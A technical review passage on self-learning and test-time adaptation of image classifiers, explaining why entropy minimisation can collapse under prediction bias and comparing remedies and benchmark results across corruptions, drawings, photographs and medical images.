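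About 85% of the gain remained, so confident, correctly classified images can't be its main source under this corruption. A plausible explanation is that noise shifts all embeddings in similar ways. Because all images share the updated parameters, an update that sorts the misclassified images into clearer groups would then do the same for the rest.

The finding does not extend to every shift. Chen and colleagues also adapted models only on images that the source model got wrong, but at severity 5 and with one image at a time, and then tested the adapted models on the full set. Tent averaged 21.7% across five networks, below the 29.0% of the unadapted models. The accuracies for ViT-Base, in percent, show how much the outcome varied:

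| Corruptions | Source model | Tent, all images | Tent, misclassified images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8.1 | 28.8 | 0.2 |
| Blur | 28.4 | 51.7 | 42.9 |
| Weather | 36.1 | 43.7 | 20.0 |
| Digital | 41.7 | 61.9 | 52.0 |

Under blur and digital corruptions, much of the gain survived, as it did for Press and colleagues. Under noise the model collapsed, although removing the images that the source model classified correctly had shrunk the adaptation set by only 8.1%. Part of the difference may come from how the results were measured. The third column covers predictions made during adaptation, while the last column gives results for the finished model, which fully reflect a late collapse. Even so, the results do not justify assuming that Tent is safe when most predictions are wrong.

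### Tighter clusters, then drift

Press and colleagues explain the gain in accuracy as a by-product of clustering. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps, on ImageNet-C and two similar collections of corrupted images. Accuracy typically rose to a peak, in what they call the first phase, and then fell, in the second. The step at which it peaked depended on the data.

To find out what changed between the phases, they tracked the embeddings of images from 16 broad classes, since many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too alike to form separate clusters. At each stage they grouped the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. They then computed two measures.

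The Silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For one embedding, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 2 and b = 4 the score is 0.5. If the cluster tightens until a = 1, it rises to 0.75.

The Shift distance measures how far the clusters lie from the training classes. Press and colleagues computed the mean embedding of each class on clean ImageNet images. They then paired each cluster centre with one class mean to minimise the total distance, and averaged the distances within pairs.

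The Silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so entropy minimisation tightens clusters whether accuracy is rising or falling. In the first phase, datasets with larger rises in the score tended to gain more accuracy (correlation 0.70), while the Shift distance hardly changed or sometimes fell. In the second phase, the Shift distance grew, and accuracy tended to fall more where it grew more (correlation −0.79). Tightening therefore seems to help as long as the clusters stay near the training classes, for which the fixed boundaries are in the right places.

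These correlations compare datasets and do not prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy, since something else, such as the growth of the class scores, could cause both. Neither measure uses the labels of the test images, so a tight cluster close to a class mean can still consist of images from other classes. Press and colleagues cite earlier work in which Tent kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 million images, so the second phase is not inevitable. They estimate accuracy from the number of predictions that change during adaptation, because the Shift distance requires clean images from the training classes, which an operator may not have.

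Self-learning has been compared to expectation-maximisation, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and adjusting the clusters to fit their points. In self-learning, the predictions are the assignments and the parameter update is the adjustment. But the update also moves the points, so the fit can improve without the clusters describing the original data any better. In a simulation with movable points, starting the cluster centres close to the true clusters led to the right groups. When the starting centres were displaced, the points at first grouped well and then settled into clusters that mixed the classes. Adaptation starts from the source model's predictions, so the model's initial errors affect the result.

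### Prediction bias before adaptation

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to the source model's predictions on the shifted images. They compared how often each class occurred with how often the model predicted it, before and after entropy minimisation. All figures are percentages of images, for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation:

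| Shift | Class | True share | Source model | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, hospital 2 to 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 2 to 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Before any update, the model classified a quarter of the foggy photographs as geysers, perhaps because fog looks like steam. Entropy minimisation made it classify almost all of them that way. At hospital 5, the source model classified 85.0% of patches as normal when only 49.6% were. It must therefore have missed at least 70% of the tumour patches, and after adaptation it missed all of them.

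Entropy minimisation reduced the bias at hospital 4, where the predicted share of normal tissue fell from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true share. It therefore amplifies bias only when the initial bias is above some level, and four cases are too few to locate that level. A strong bias also implies many errors, so the effect of bias can't be separated from the effect of low accuracy in general in these cases.

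Other results from the same experiments help explain how adaptation can work without labels. Averaged over all pairs of hospitals, the unadapted ResNet-50 had a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes) of 87.4%. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it gives a random tumour patch a higher tumour score than a random normal patch, was 97.0%. The model's scores still usually separated the two classes, and many of its errors came from a boundary in the wrong place relative to the shifted embeddings. Correcting this misplacement requires no new information about tumours. Tent raised the balanced accuracy slightly, to 87.9%, but lowered the ROC-AUC to 93.9%, so it damaged some of the information that separated the classes.

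### How a bias feeds itself

The account of Nielen and colleagues has four steps:

1. The shift moves the embeddings while the class boundaries stay where they are. Some images of class A land in the region of class B.
2. The model now predicts B too often. Entropy minimisation makes each image's leading class more likely, so more images push the shared parameters towards B than towards A.
3. Images close together in the embedding space receive similar changes. Some images near the boundary on A's side move with their neighbours and cross it.
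4. The next batch contains more predictions of B, and the push towards B is stronger.

Take ten images and two classes. Each image has a score y, which is positive if the model favours B and negative if it favours A, and the probability of B is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−y)). Suppose that the only adjustable parameter is an offset added to all ten scores. Minimising entropy then moves the offset in proportion to

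Σ y · p · (1 − p)

Suppose seven images have a score of 1 and three have a score of −1. Each pushes with a strength of 0.197, the seven towards B and the three away from it, so the net push towards B is 0.79. Once the offset reaches 0.5, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The seven images then push with a strength of 0.224 each and the three push back with 0.118 each, so the net push rises to 1.21. At an offset of 1, the three images reach the boundary, and after that all ten push towards B.

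The outcome changes if the images start further from the boundary. With scores of 3 and −3, the net push is initially 0.54. As the offset grows, the predictions for the seven images approach certainty, where the entropy gradient fades, while those for the other three move into the range where it is strong. The opposing pushes cancel at an offset of about 0.75, and no image changes class. With the same seven-to-three split, the offset can therefore settle or keep growing, depending on how well separated the classes remain after the shift. A real network has thousands of adjustable parameters, so the example shows only that the loop can work this way.

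The last stage has a proof. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, show that if every image in a batch has the same leading class, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−L), where L is the mean entropy. At a mean entropy of 0.5 the class must have at least 61% of the probability, and at 0.1 at least 90%. The inequality holds for any classifier, but only once all images agree. In the fog example a quarter of them did, so the proof covers the end of the process and not the route to it. (Kang and Guo studied models of the CLIP type, which match images with text, and in which corruption makes the embeddings of different images more alike.)

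*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) treats large, noisy gradients as part of the problem. Its method adapts only on low-entropy images and adds penalties on the embeddings. Nielen and colleagues tested the gradient explanation by measuring the gradient each image produced before any update. They sorted the images into bands by gradient size and adapted separately on each band. The bands gave nearly the same results, both where adaptation worked and where it collapsed. They conclude that the large gradients seen just before a collapse are an effect of it. Because they ranked the images before adaptation, the test can't rule out harm from gradients that become large later.

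Skipping uncertain images can still help, for a different reason. These images lie near the class boundaries, and a bias has put many of them on the wrong side. Nielen and colleagues argue that leaving them out opens a gap where merged clusters can separate.

### Two accounts of one process?

The two groups mostly studied different situations. Nielen and colleagues observed collapse in fog within a few hundred batches, while Press and colleagues followed runs of 50,000 steps. The removal experiment used Gaussian noise at severity 3. Nielen and colleagues found almost no bias under this corruption, although they used a different version of ResNet-50.

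The results fit together if the initial bias determines how long the first phase lasts. With little bias, the clusters form around the right class means, and accuracy rises until the clusters drift away from them. With a strong bias, many images belong to the wrong cluster from the start, so tightening the clusters does harm almost at once. The simulation with displaced centres includes this second case. The combined account is an inference, because neither paper reports the measure used in the other.

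They do differ on what causes the late decline. Nielen and colleagues call prediction bias the root cause of collapse. Drift could also reduce accuracy without bias, if images moved into wrong regions in all directions, leaving the predicted class shares even. To tell drift from bias, researchers could record the class shares and the Shift distance throughout one long run under mild corruption. If accuracy fell while the shares stayed even, drift would be a separate failure mode. If the shares became uneven first, drift would more likely be a symptom of bias.

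A stronger test would be to hold the predicted class shares equal for 50,000 steps and check whether accuracy still fell. If it did, correcting the bias would at best delay the decline, and an operator would also need to limit how far the model moves from its source weights.

### Rewarding variety across a batch

Collapse scores perfectly under entropy minimisation because the loss considers one image at a time. A term that depends on the whole batch can change this. Let pᵢ be the prediction for image i and p̄ the average prediction over a batch of B images. The mutual information between images and predicted classes is

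I = H(p̄) − (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

The first part is large when the predictions across the batch cover many classes. The second part is the mean entropy that Tent minimises. Maximising I therefore makes each prediction confident and the set of predictions varied. The idea is older than test-time adaptation. Kang and Guo cite work from 2010 that used it for clustering.

Suppose a model gives two images class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. Subtracting the mean entropy of the two predictions, 0.325, gives I = 0.368. If both images have probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), I is zero, and it stays zero if the model becomes certain that both belong to the first class. Collapse therefore has the worst possible value of I, whereas it has the best possible value under entropy minimisation.

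The term is weakest where the model needs it most. If all predictions in a batch are identical, I is zero whatever class they favour, and a small change to them produces no first-order improvement. Kang and Guo therefore add a penalty for distance from a reference distribution π. Their loss is

(1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ π)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. If π gives every class the same probability and λ = 1, minimising this loss is the same as maximising I. With λ above 1, the best solution provably keeps some probability on every class even when all predictions are identical.

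Plain mutual information (I) favours equal class frequencies within each batch. If a wildlife camera produces 80% empty frames and 20% frames with animals, a model that labels all of them correctly and with certainty has I = 0.500. Relabelling enough empty frames as animals to reach an even split raises I to 0.693, so the objective favours the less accurate model. This preference does little harm in a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, since only about two pairs of images share a class. When images arrive in class order, however, a batch may contain a single class, and rewarding varied predictions then encourages wrong labels.

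Kang and Guo relax the assumption by estimating π from the first batches of the stream. They use the model's ranking of the classes rather than its probabilities, which carry the bias they want to remove. With a CLIP model on CIFAR-10-C, this gave 79.5% accuracy, almost the same as using the true class frequencies. Using the model's average probabilities gave 68.0%. But CIFAR-10-C contains equally many images of each class, so the experiment does not show whether the method can find unequal frequencies. The method also keeps π fixed after the first batches, so it assumes the class mix does not change later.

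### Reweighting by predicted class

Distribution Shift Bias Reduction, or DSBR, is the remedy that Nielen and colleagues derive from their account. It keeps the entropy loss but gives less weight to images whose predicted class is common:

L = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) / (K · P(ŷᵢ))

K is the number of classes, ŷᵢ is the predicted class of image i, and P(k) is an estimate of how often the model predicts class k. After each batch, in which class k is the prediction for n(k) images, the method updates the estimate:

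new P(k) = α · old P(k) + (1 − α) · n(k)/B

Every P(k) starts at 1/K, and α is 0.9 by default.

If "geyser" accounts for 25.5% of predictions among 1,000 classes, each image predicted as "geyser" gets a weight of about 0.004. An image whose predicted class accounts for 0.1% of predictions gets a weight of 1. Each predicted class contributes the same total weight, however many images it has. In the example with ten images, the weights are 0.71 for the seven and 1.67 for the three, and their pushes cancel exactly. In the fog experiment, the bias under DSBR had vanished by about batch 400, while Tent collapsed.

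The running average matters when there are more classes than images in a batch. With α = 0.9, it covers about the last ten batches, or 640 images at a batch size of 64, which gives only a rough estimate for 1,000 classes. With α = 0.99, it covers about ten times as many. For single images without a running average, all weights are equal and DSBR reduces to Tent with a rescaled loss.

DSBR is based on the assumption that each class should influence the update equally. When the model is certain about every image, the loss is zero whatever the class proportions, so a correct 80/20 split is not penalised, but the assumption matters for uncertain images. In a screening clinic where 95% of slides are normal, a slide predicted to show a tumour counts 19 times as much as one predicted to be normal, even if the tumour prediction is a false alarm. Nielen and colleagues still measured gains on test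 sets with strongly unequal classes, but they warn that the estimate of P may deteriorate under label shift and with very small batches.

DSBR's weights weaken the push towards collapse, but a fully collapsed model still has zero loss, the minimum possible. The method therefore has to act before the bias has taken over.

### Asymmetric designs

ZeroSiam, the method of Chen and colleagues that inserts a small linear layer before the classifier, works without estimating class shares. With p(o) for the prediction made through that layer and p(r) for the ordinary one, the loss for one image is

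L = H(p(o)) + α · [KL(p(o) ‖ p(r)) + KL(p(r) ‖ p(o))]

with α = 1 (this α is unrelated to the one in DSBR). The two predictions agree at the start, so the first update to the network is the same as Tent's. If the layer never changed, the method would remain identical to Tent.

A single linear layer can quickly learn to push all images towards one class, which is an easy way to lower entropy. Its prediction then differs from the ordinary one, and the growing penalty protects the model. Chen and colleagues found that the layer moved away from its starting point faster on streams with more uneven class order, where there is more of this shortcut to learn. With ViT-Base on class-ordered images, even a fixed layer with small random changes gave about four fifths of ZeroSiam's gain over Tent. A deeper trained layer did no better than the single linear one.

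Chen and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the training process, that the entropy settles above zero. The loss function alone does not guarantee this, because the entropy and the penalty are both zero when both predictions are certain of the same class for every image. The safeguard therefore comes from how training proceeds, and the experiments are better evidence for it than the loss function is.

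The ZeroSiam loss makes no explicit assumption about class frequencies. Uneven batches did not hurt its accuracy, which averaged 52.9% over five networks on class-ordered streams, slightly higher than on shuffled ones. When the models adapted only on images they had initially misclassified, ZeroSiam still averaged 52.0%, against Tent's 21.7%. However, no term in the loss moves the predicted class frequencies towards the true ones. If the source model already overpredicts a class, ZeroSiam can keep that bias from growing as much, but any correction has to come from the clustering.

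## Checking whether the shift is one that self-learning can fix

Whether self-learning is worth using depends first on how the new images differ from the training images. The gains are largest when all the images have the same kind of damage, such as noise or blur. They are smaller for drawings and close to zero for ordinary photographs from a new source. Under some shifts, self-learning makes the model worse even with the best settings.

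### Corruptions

In 2022, Rusak and colleagues gave these figures for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

| Method | mCE | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 76.7 | |
| Re-estimation only | 62.2 | 14.5 |
| Tent | 53.5 | 23.2 |
| RPL | 50.5 | 26.2 |

Re-estimation accounts for 55% of RPL's improvement and about 62% of Tent's. It involves no training, so an operator who uses it alone avoids the feedback loop that leads to collapse.

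Re-estimation and training on pseudo-labels both suit corruptions such as noise or blur, which affect every image in much the same way. Re-estimation improves the predictions, so training starts from better pseudo-labels.

Self-learning can lower the error only slightly when the shift has barely raised it. With the larger ResNeXt-101, after re-estimation, RPL lowered the error by a further 15.8 points on glass blur but by only 1.7 points on brightened images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 6.7% of brightened images before adaptation, 6.8% after re-estimation and 6.9% after entropy minimisation.

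Self-learning can also fail when the corruption is severe. At severity 5, RPL lowered the average error of a small ResNet-18 from 85.4% to 61.9%, but on low-contrast images the error only fell from 96.6% to 93.2%. Those images still contained usable information, since a ResNet-18 adapted with test-time training, which adds a second task such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, both in training and in use, had an error of 64.7% on them. The source model's error is a poor guide to what adaptation can achieve on a corruption. On Gaussian noise, the ResNet-18 adapted with RPL started from an even higher error, 98.8%, but ended at 71.3%.

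### Drawings, paintings and sketches

On the renditions in ImageNet-R, RPL lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 54.1%, and entropy minimisation lowered it to 56.1%. These figures pool many styles, so they don't show which styles benefit.

Rusak and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-D, which keeps the styles apart. They took DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in six styles, and kept the 164 classes that correspond to classes in ImageNet. Some of these are broader than ImageNet's own, so for a picture of a bird they accept any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes. The figures are error rates in percent:

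| Style | ResNet-50, source | Re-estimation | Entropy | RPL | EfficientNet-L2, source | Entropy | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 40.1 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 37.3 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| Painting | 65.1 | 63.5 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| Clip art | 76.0 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Sketch | 82.0 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 56.4 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Infograph | 89.6 | 88.2 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
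| Quickdraw | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

The error fell most on clip art and sketches, by 12.4 and 9.0 points with ResNet-50 and RPL. Re-estimating the means and variances contributed less than half of either gain and under a quarter of the gain on paintings, so training matters more here than for corruptions. This is plausibly because drawings differ from photographs in texture and outline, which new means and variances can't correct.

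Quickdraw consists of rough doodles. RPL raised the error on it for both networks in the table and for a third, a ResNet-50 trained with stronger data augmentation, whose error rose from 98.2% to 99.1%. With the ordinary ResNet-50, entropy minimisation gave a slightly lower error than the source model but a higher one than re-estimation alone, so the training step raised the error there too.

The results for Infograph, which contains information graphics, depended on the network. RPL lowered ResNet-50's error by 4.5 points, but the error of the much stronger EfficientNet-L2 rose from 77.9% to 94.3%.

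### The role of starting accuracy

Rusak and colleagues suspect that adaptation fails on Infograph and Quickdraw because the models misclassify most of these images from the start and so produce poor pseudo-labels. ImageNet-A is the extreme case for ResNet-50, because it consists of photographs which that network misclassified, so all of its initial pseudo-labels are wrong. RPL raised its accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, about what random guessing would achieve. EfficientNet-L2 classifies most of the same photographs correctly, and RPL raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2%.

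Wrong pseudo-labels can't be the whole explanation, however. In the removal experiment by Press and colleagues, Tent still worked without the images the model had initially classified correctly, probably because all the images had the same noise. The photographs in ImageNet-A share no such distortion. Low starting accuracy is probably most harmful when the errors have no common cause that the adjustable parameters can correct.

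In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) directly tested how a model's starting accuracy affects adaptation. They saved a ResNet-26 at different stages of its training on CIFAR-10 and adapted each version to CIFAR10-C. Versions that were more accurate before adaptation were also more accurate after it, but this would be true even if adaptation did nothing. A more informative result is that SHOT, a method that combines pseudo-labels with an entropy term, could lower the accuracy of the weakest versions.

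Starting accuracy alone does not predict whether self-learning helps on Infograph. Before adaptation, EfficientNet-L2 classified 22.1% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 only 10.4%, yet EfficientNet-L2 got worse and ResNet-50 improved. The settings may partly explain this. Rusak and colleagues had to adapt EfficientNet-L2 in batches of 8 because of memory limits, compared with 128 for ResNet-50, and they had chosen the learning rates on corrupted photographs.

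Prediction bias is another possible cause of failure. ResNet-50's most frequent predictions included "website" for infographics, "comic book" for clip art and paintings, and "envelope" for sketches. The network was often recognising the style of the picture instead of the object in it. On Infograph and Quickdraw, about three quarters of its predictions were ImageNet classes that do not occur in ImageNet-D. The share was also high on clip art, at 59%, even though adaptation worked well there, so a high share is a warning sign but does not show that adaptation will fail. The analysis covered only ResNet-50, so it leaves open whether a similar bias caused the larger network's failure.

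### Photographs from a new source

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, ran Tent on several kinds of shift under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 and batches of ten images. They tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum. The table shows the accuracy of the best one in percent, which they picked using the test labels (oracle selection):

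| Test set | Source model | Tent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 17.97 | 31.37 | +13.40 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 38.92 | +2.75 |
| ImageNetV2 | 58.72 | 58.89 | +0.17 |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.71 | 52.24 | −2.47 |

On ImageNetV2, the set of newly collected photographs, the gain is only 17 more correct answers out of 10,000, and finding the combination that achieved it required labels. Choosing the combination with the lowest entropy instead reduced accuracy to 55.82%.

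DomainNet-126 contains 126 of DomainNet's classes in four styles. Tent did not match the source model's accuracy there under any combination of settings, although entropy minimisation helped in most styles of ImageNet-D, whose pictures come from the same collection. The small batches are a likely reason. The two groups' results on ImageNet-R can be roughly compared, because both started from a ResNet-50 with about 36.2% accuracy. Entropy minimisation gained 7.7 points with batches of 128 and 2.75 points with batches of ten, but the groups also used different schedules, so batch size may not explain the whole gap.

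Cygert and colleagues compared seven methods, and only AdaContrast beat the source model on DomainNet-126, scoring 56.51%. AdaContrast updates all the model's weights and also trains the model to treat altered copies of an image alike.

On a mild shift, re-estimation can do more damage than the training that follows it. Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, using the true labels to choose the settings. The source model's error was 12.8%. Re-estimation raised it to 19.0%, and Tent then lowered it only to 17.9%. The stored statistics come from the whole training set and still fit the new photographs, so replacing them with estimates from one batch mainly adds noise. On PACS, which shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, re-estimation lowered the error from 39.5% to 27.6%, and Tent lowered it to 22.7%.

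A model can still improve on photographs like these by other means. MEMO, which resets the model for each image, lowered the error on CIFAR10.1 to 10.8%. In tests by Cygert and colleagues, it raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 58.72% to 63.20%. These gains probably come from combining several views of each image, since there is little shift to correct.

### Images from many sources at once

Rusak and colleagues also adapted models to three of the WILDS datasets. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells that have received one of 1,139 genetic treatments, which the model has to identify. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. The figures are accuracies in percent on the test images:

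| Dataset | Source model | Re-estimation | Entropy | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 63.1 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 91.0 |
| RxRx1 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| FMoW | 52.9 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.1 |

On Camelyon17, where the tissue slides come from a new hospital, re-estimating the stored statistics accounted for 24.9 of the 28.5 points that entropy minimisation gained. This probably overstates how much re-estimation helps with a change of hospital, because it also raised the same model's accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, from 81.4% to 97.8%. The stored statistics were apparently poor even for images from those hospitals, so part of the gain came from correcting that existing fault. The result also comes from a single training run, and accuracy on this dataset varies a lot between runs.

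None of the methods tested helped on RxRx1 or FMoW. Preliminary experiments on two more WILDS datasets, one of wildlife camera photos and one of satellite images for mapping poverty, also showed no improvement. Rusak and colleagues think this is because these test sets mix many sources, with few images from each. The Camelyon17 test images all come from one hospital.

Mixing images from different regions in a batch can shrink the differences within each region, which help to tell classes apart. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 on images from one region and −2 on images from another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.06. After normalisation, the regions' means are 0.97 and −0.97, so the regions still differ, but the standard deviation within each is only 0.24. If the model normalised each region separately,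 both would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. Adapting to each region or laboratory batch of the same datasets separately would test it directly, but Rusak and colleagues do not report doing this. Class frequencies may also differ between the sources, which would be a second obstacle.

### Spurious correlations

In all the shifts so far, the features that identify a class stay valid. A spurious correlation links a class to a feature that often appears with it in the training images but doesn't define it, such as the water behind a seabird. If the correlation changes after deployment, a model that relied on it has learned the wrong rule.

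Zhao and colleagues tested this case on two datasets. In Colored MNIST, the model has to sort handwritten digits into two groups. Colour predicts the group in training, but mostly points to the wrong one at test time. In Waterbirds, photographs show land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and most training images pair each bird with its usual background. The Waterbirds score is the worst-group error, meaning the error on whichever combination of bird and background the model finds hardest. The figures are errors in percent with oracle selection:

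| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 85.6 | 29.1 |
| Re-estimation | 83.9 | 38.1 |
| Tent, reset after each batch | 83.9 | 37.7 |
| Tent, online | 84.3 | 24.2 |
| Test-time training, online | 67.1 | 24.0 |

On Colored MNIST, random guessing would give an error of 50%. Every method did worse, though test-time training came closest. A model that relies on colour can be confident and wrong on most images, and entropy minimisation then makes it more confident in those wrong answers. The unlabelled images show that colours and digits now occur in new combinations, but not whether the label depends on the colour or the digit.

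Online Tent's improvement on Waterbirds relied on the labels. The oracle protocol adapts the model to each batch for several steps and can keep whichever version scores best against the true labels. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Tent improves on Waterbirds only with this kind of selection, which no deployment can use. If an operator knows that a shortcut the model relied on no longer works, they need labelled images.

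### Medical images

Nielen and colleagues tested Tent on four collections of medical images, using networks with group normalisation, which have no batch statistics to re-estimate. They scored the final model on held-out images, so the scores reflect any collapse late in adaptation. Balanced accuracy rose by 1.9 points on tumour slides from different organs, by 1.4 on brain scans and by 0.5 on the Camelyon17 slides, but fell by 0.6 on mammograms. The average gain was 0.8 points.

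Average accuracy can rise even when adaptation fails completely on some hospitals. For Camelyon17, a separate model was trained on each of five hospitals and adapted to each of the other four, giving 20 pairs of hospitals. The average rose, but accuracy on a substantial fraction of the pairs fell to about 50%, the chance level for two classes. In a hypothetical case where 16 pairs reached 97% and four fell to 50%, the average would be 87.6%, slightly above the 87.4% of the unadapted models.

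The same target hospital can be easy for one model and hard for another. On slides from hospital 5, the unadapted model from hospital 3 had a balanced accuracy of 96.4%, while the one from hospital 2 had 64.2%. The hospital 2 model collapsed when adapted to these slides, labelling every patch as normal. It remained stable when adapted to hospital 4, where its accuracy had been 92.2% before adaptation. A vendor's report that adaptation works at a certain hospital is therefore weak evidence that it will work there for a model with different training data.

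The collapse from 64.2% contrasts with the Camelyon17 result of Rusak and colleagues, whose model rose from 63.1% to 91.6%. Their network had batch normalisation, and re-estimating its statistics raised accuracy to 88.0% before entropy minimisation added the rest. The two models also differed in architecture and number of training hospitals, so the comparison is not controlled. It does suggest that, for a network with batch normalisation, accuracy after re-estimation is a better guide than accuracy before it to whether self-learning will help.

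Many medical systems perform segmentation, in which the model classifies each pixel, for example to outline a tumour. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared 20 methods on seven types of medical image with the same kind of network. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The table covers the four types for which they considered the shift relatively mild:

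| Images | Training source | New source, unadapted | Tent | SFDA-FSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.955 | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.932 |
| Bowel tissue slides | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.871 |
| Skin lesions | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.926 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.966 |

Tent recovered half of the lost score on chest X-rays, about an eighth on retinal images and almost none on skin lesions. It made results worse on the tissue slides, where only six of the 20 methods improved the Dice score. The size of the initial loss does not predict these results, since the loss was largest for skin lesions and smallest for the slides.

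SFDA-FSM had the highest score on all four types. It changes the appearance of images by replacing their low-frequency content, which carries overall brightness and colour, and preserves edges and fine texture. When the shift is mainly in appearance, correcting the images may therefore be a better first choice than entropy minimisation. On the slides and X-rays, SFDA-FSM scored higher on the new images than the model did on images from its own training source. The new images may have been easier to segment. If so, the gap between the first two columns understates the effect of the shift.

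Yu and colleagues used only one pair of sources for each type of image, so their results can't show whether Tent fails on tissue slides generally or only on the pair they tested. The hospital results above show that the choice of pair can matter a lot.

### A test for a new shift

An operator can check a new shift in five steps, and only the last of them involves training:

1. Find out whether the images in each batch share the same change. Images from one scanner or one camera usually do. If the batches mix many sources, sort the images by source first, or leave the model as it is.

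2. Consider which features the model may be using, and whether they still go with the same classes. If a background, a colour or a scanner's markings predicted the class in training and no longer do, collect labels and retrain.

3. Label about 200 of the new images and measure the source model on them. If its accuracy is within a few points of its usual level, do not adapt. Otherwise, if the network has batch normalisation, run re-estimation on the same images and count the changes. Suppose it corrects 30 predictions and spoils 10. The gain is then 10 points, with a standard error of about 3. If re-estimation recovers most of the lost accuracy, it may be all that is needed.

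4. Compare how often the model predicts each class with how often the class should occur, using the re-estimated model if step 3 favoured it. In the cases that Nielen and colleagues examined, entropy minimisation coped with an excess of 13 percentage points in one class and collapsed with excesses of 25 and 35 points. A large excess therefore rules out plain entropy minimisation, and a moderate one calls for a cautious trial.

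5. Run the trial on a copy of the model, separately for each hospital, camera or site, and score the final model on labelled images from that site. Decide site by site, because a good average can include sites where the model has collapsed.

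## Choosing the model and the layers to update

Before a trial, the operator must choose which network to adapt and which of its weights to update. Most results so far come from convolutional networks in which only the affine parameters were updated. That choice is well tested on artificial corruptions but less clearly right for transformers and for changes of style. The source model also matters a great deal, because a strong network without adaptation often outperforms a weaker one that has been adapted.

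### Affine parameters, the last layer or all weights

Rusak and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with RPL and varied which weights could change. The figures are mCE on the four hold-out corruptions:

| Weights updated | Number of weights | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 0 | 69.5 |
| Last layer | 2 million | 60.2 |
| All | 22.6 million | 51.5 |
| Affine parameters | about 53,000 | 48.9 |

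(The paper puts the affine parameters at 5,300. A standard ResNet-50 has 26,560 normalised channels with two parameters each, or 53,120, so the printed figure has probably lost a digit.)

Re-estimating the batch statistics alone also gives 60.2 on these corruptions, so training the last layer added nothing. Training that layer on the model's own predictions fits the class boundaries to those predictions but doesn't correct the shift in the embeddings of the corrupted images.

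Updating all the weights includes updating the affine parameters, yet it did worse. More adjustable weights give the network more ways to become confident without classifying better. A smaller network shows this in more detail. Rusak and colleagues used entropy minimisation to adapt a WideResNet with group normalisation to CIFAR10-C, once through the affine parameters and once through all weights. These are the average errors in percent:

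| Corruptions | Source model | Affine parameters | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of noise | 33.8 | 35.0 | 48.3 |
| The other twelve | 14.9 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| All fifteen | 18.6 | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Updating all weights did at least as well as updating only the affine parameters on the twelve corruptions other than noise, but much worse on all three kinds of noise. A high starting error alone does not explain these failures, because glass blur started at 31.9% error and still improved. Updating all weights made both the gains and the losses larger, so an operator who cannot measure accuracy during deployment should prefer to update only the affine parameters.

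### When the shift is a change of style

Adjusting the affine parameters may be enough to undo noise or blur, but recognising a drawing may need features that the network computes poorly or not at all. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on both kinds of shift. The table gives percentage accuracies for ResNet-50 on the most severe level of ImageNet-C and averaged over twelve pairs of styles in DomainNet-126. Tent, EATA and CoTTA made ten passes over the images.

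| Method | Weights updated | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | none | 18.2 | 56.7 |
| Re-estimation | none | 31.7 | 59.0 |
| Tent | affine | 44.9 | 58.4 |
| EATA | affine | 51.0 | 61.1 |
| CoTTA | all | 46.6 | 66.3 |
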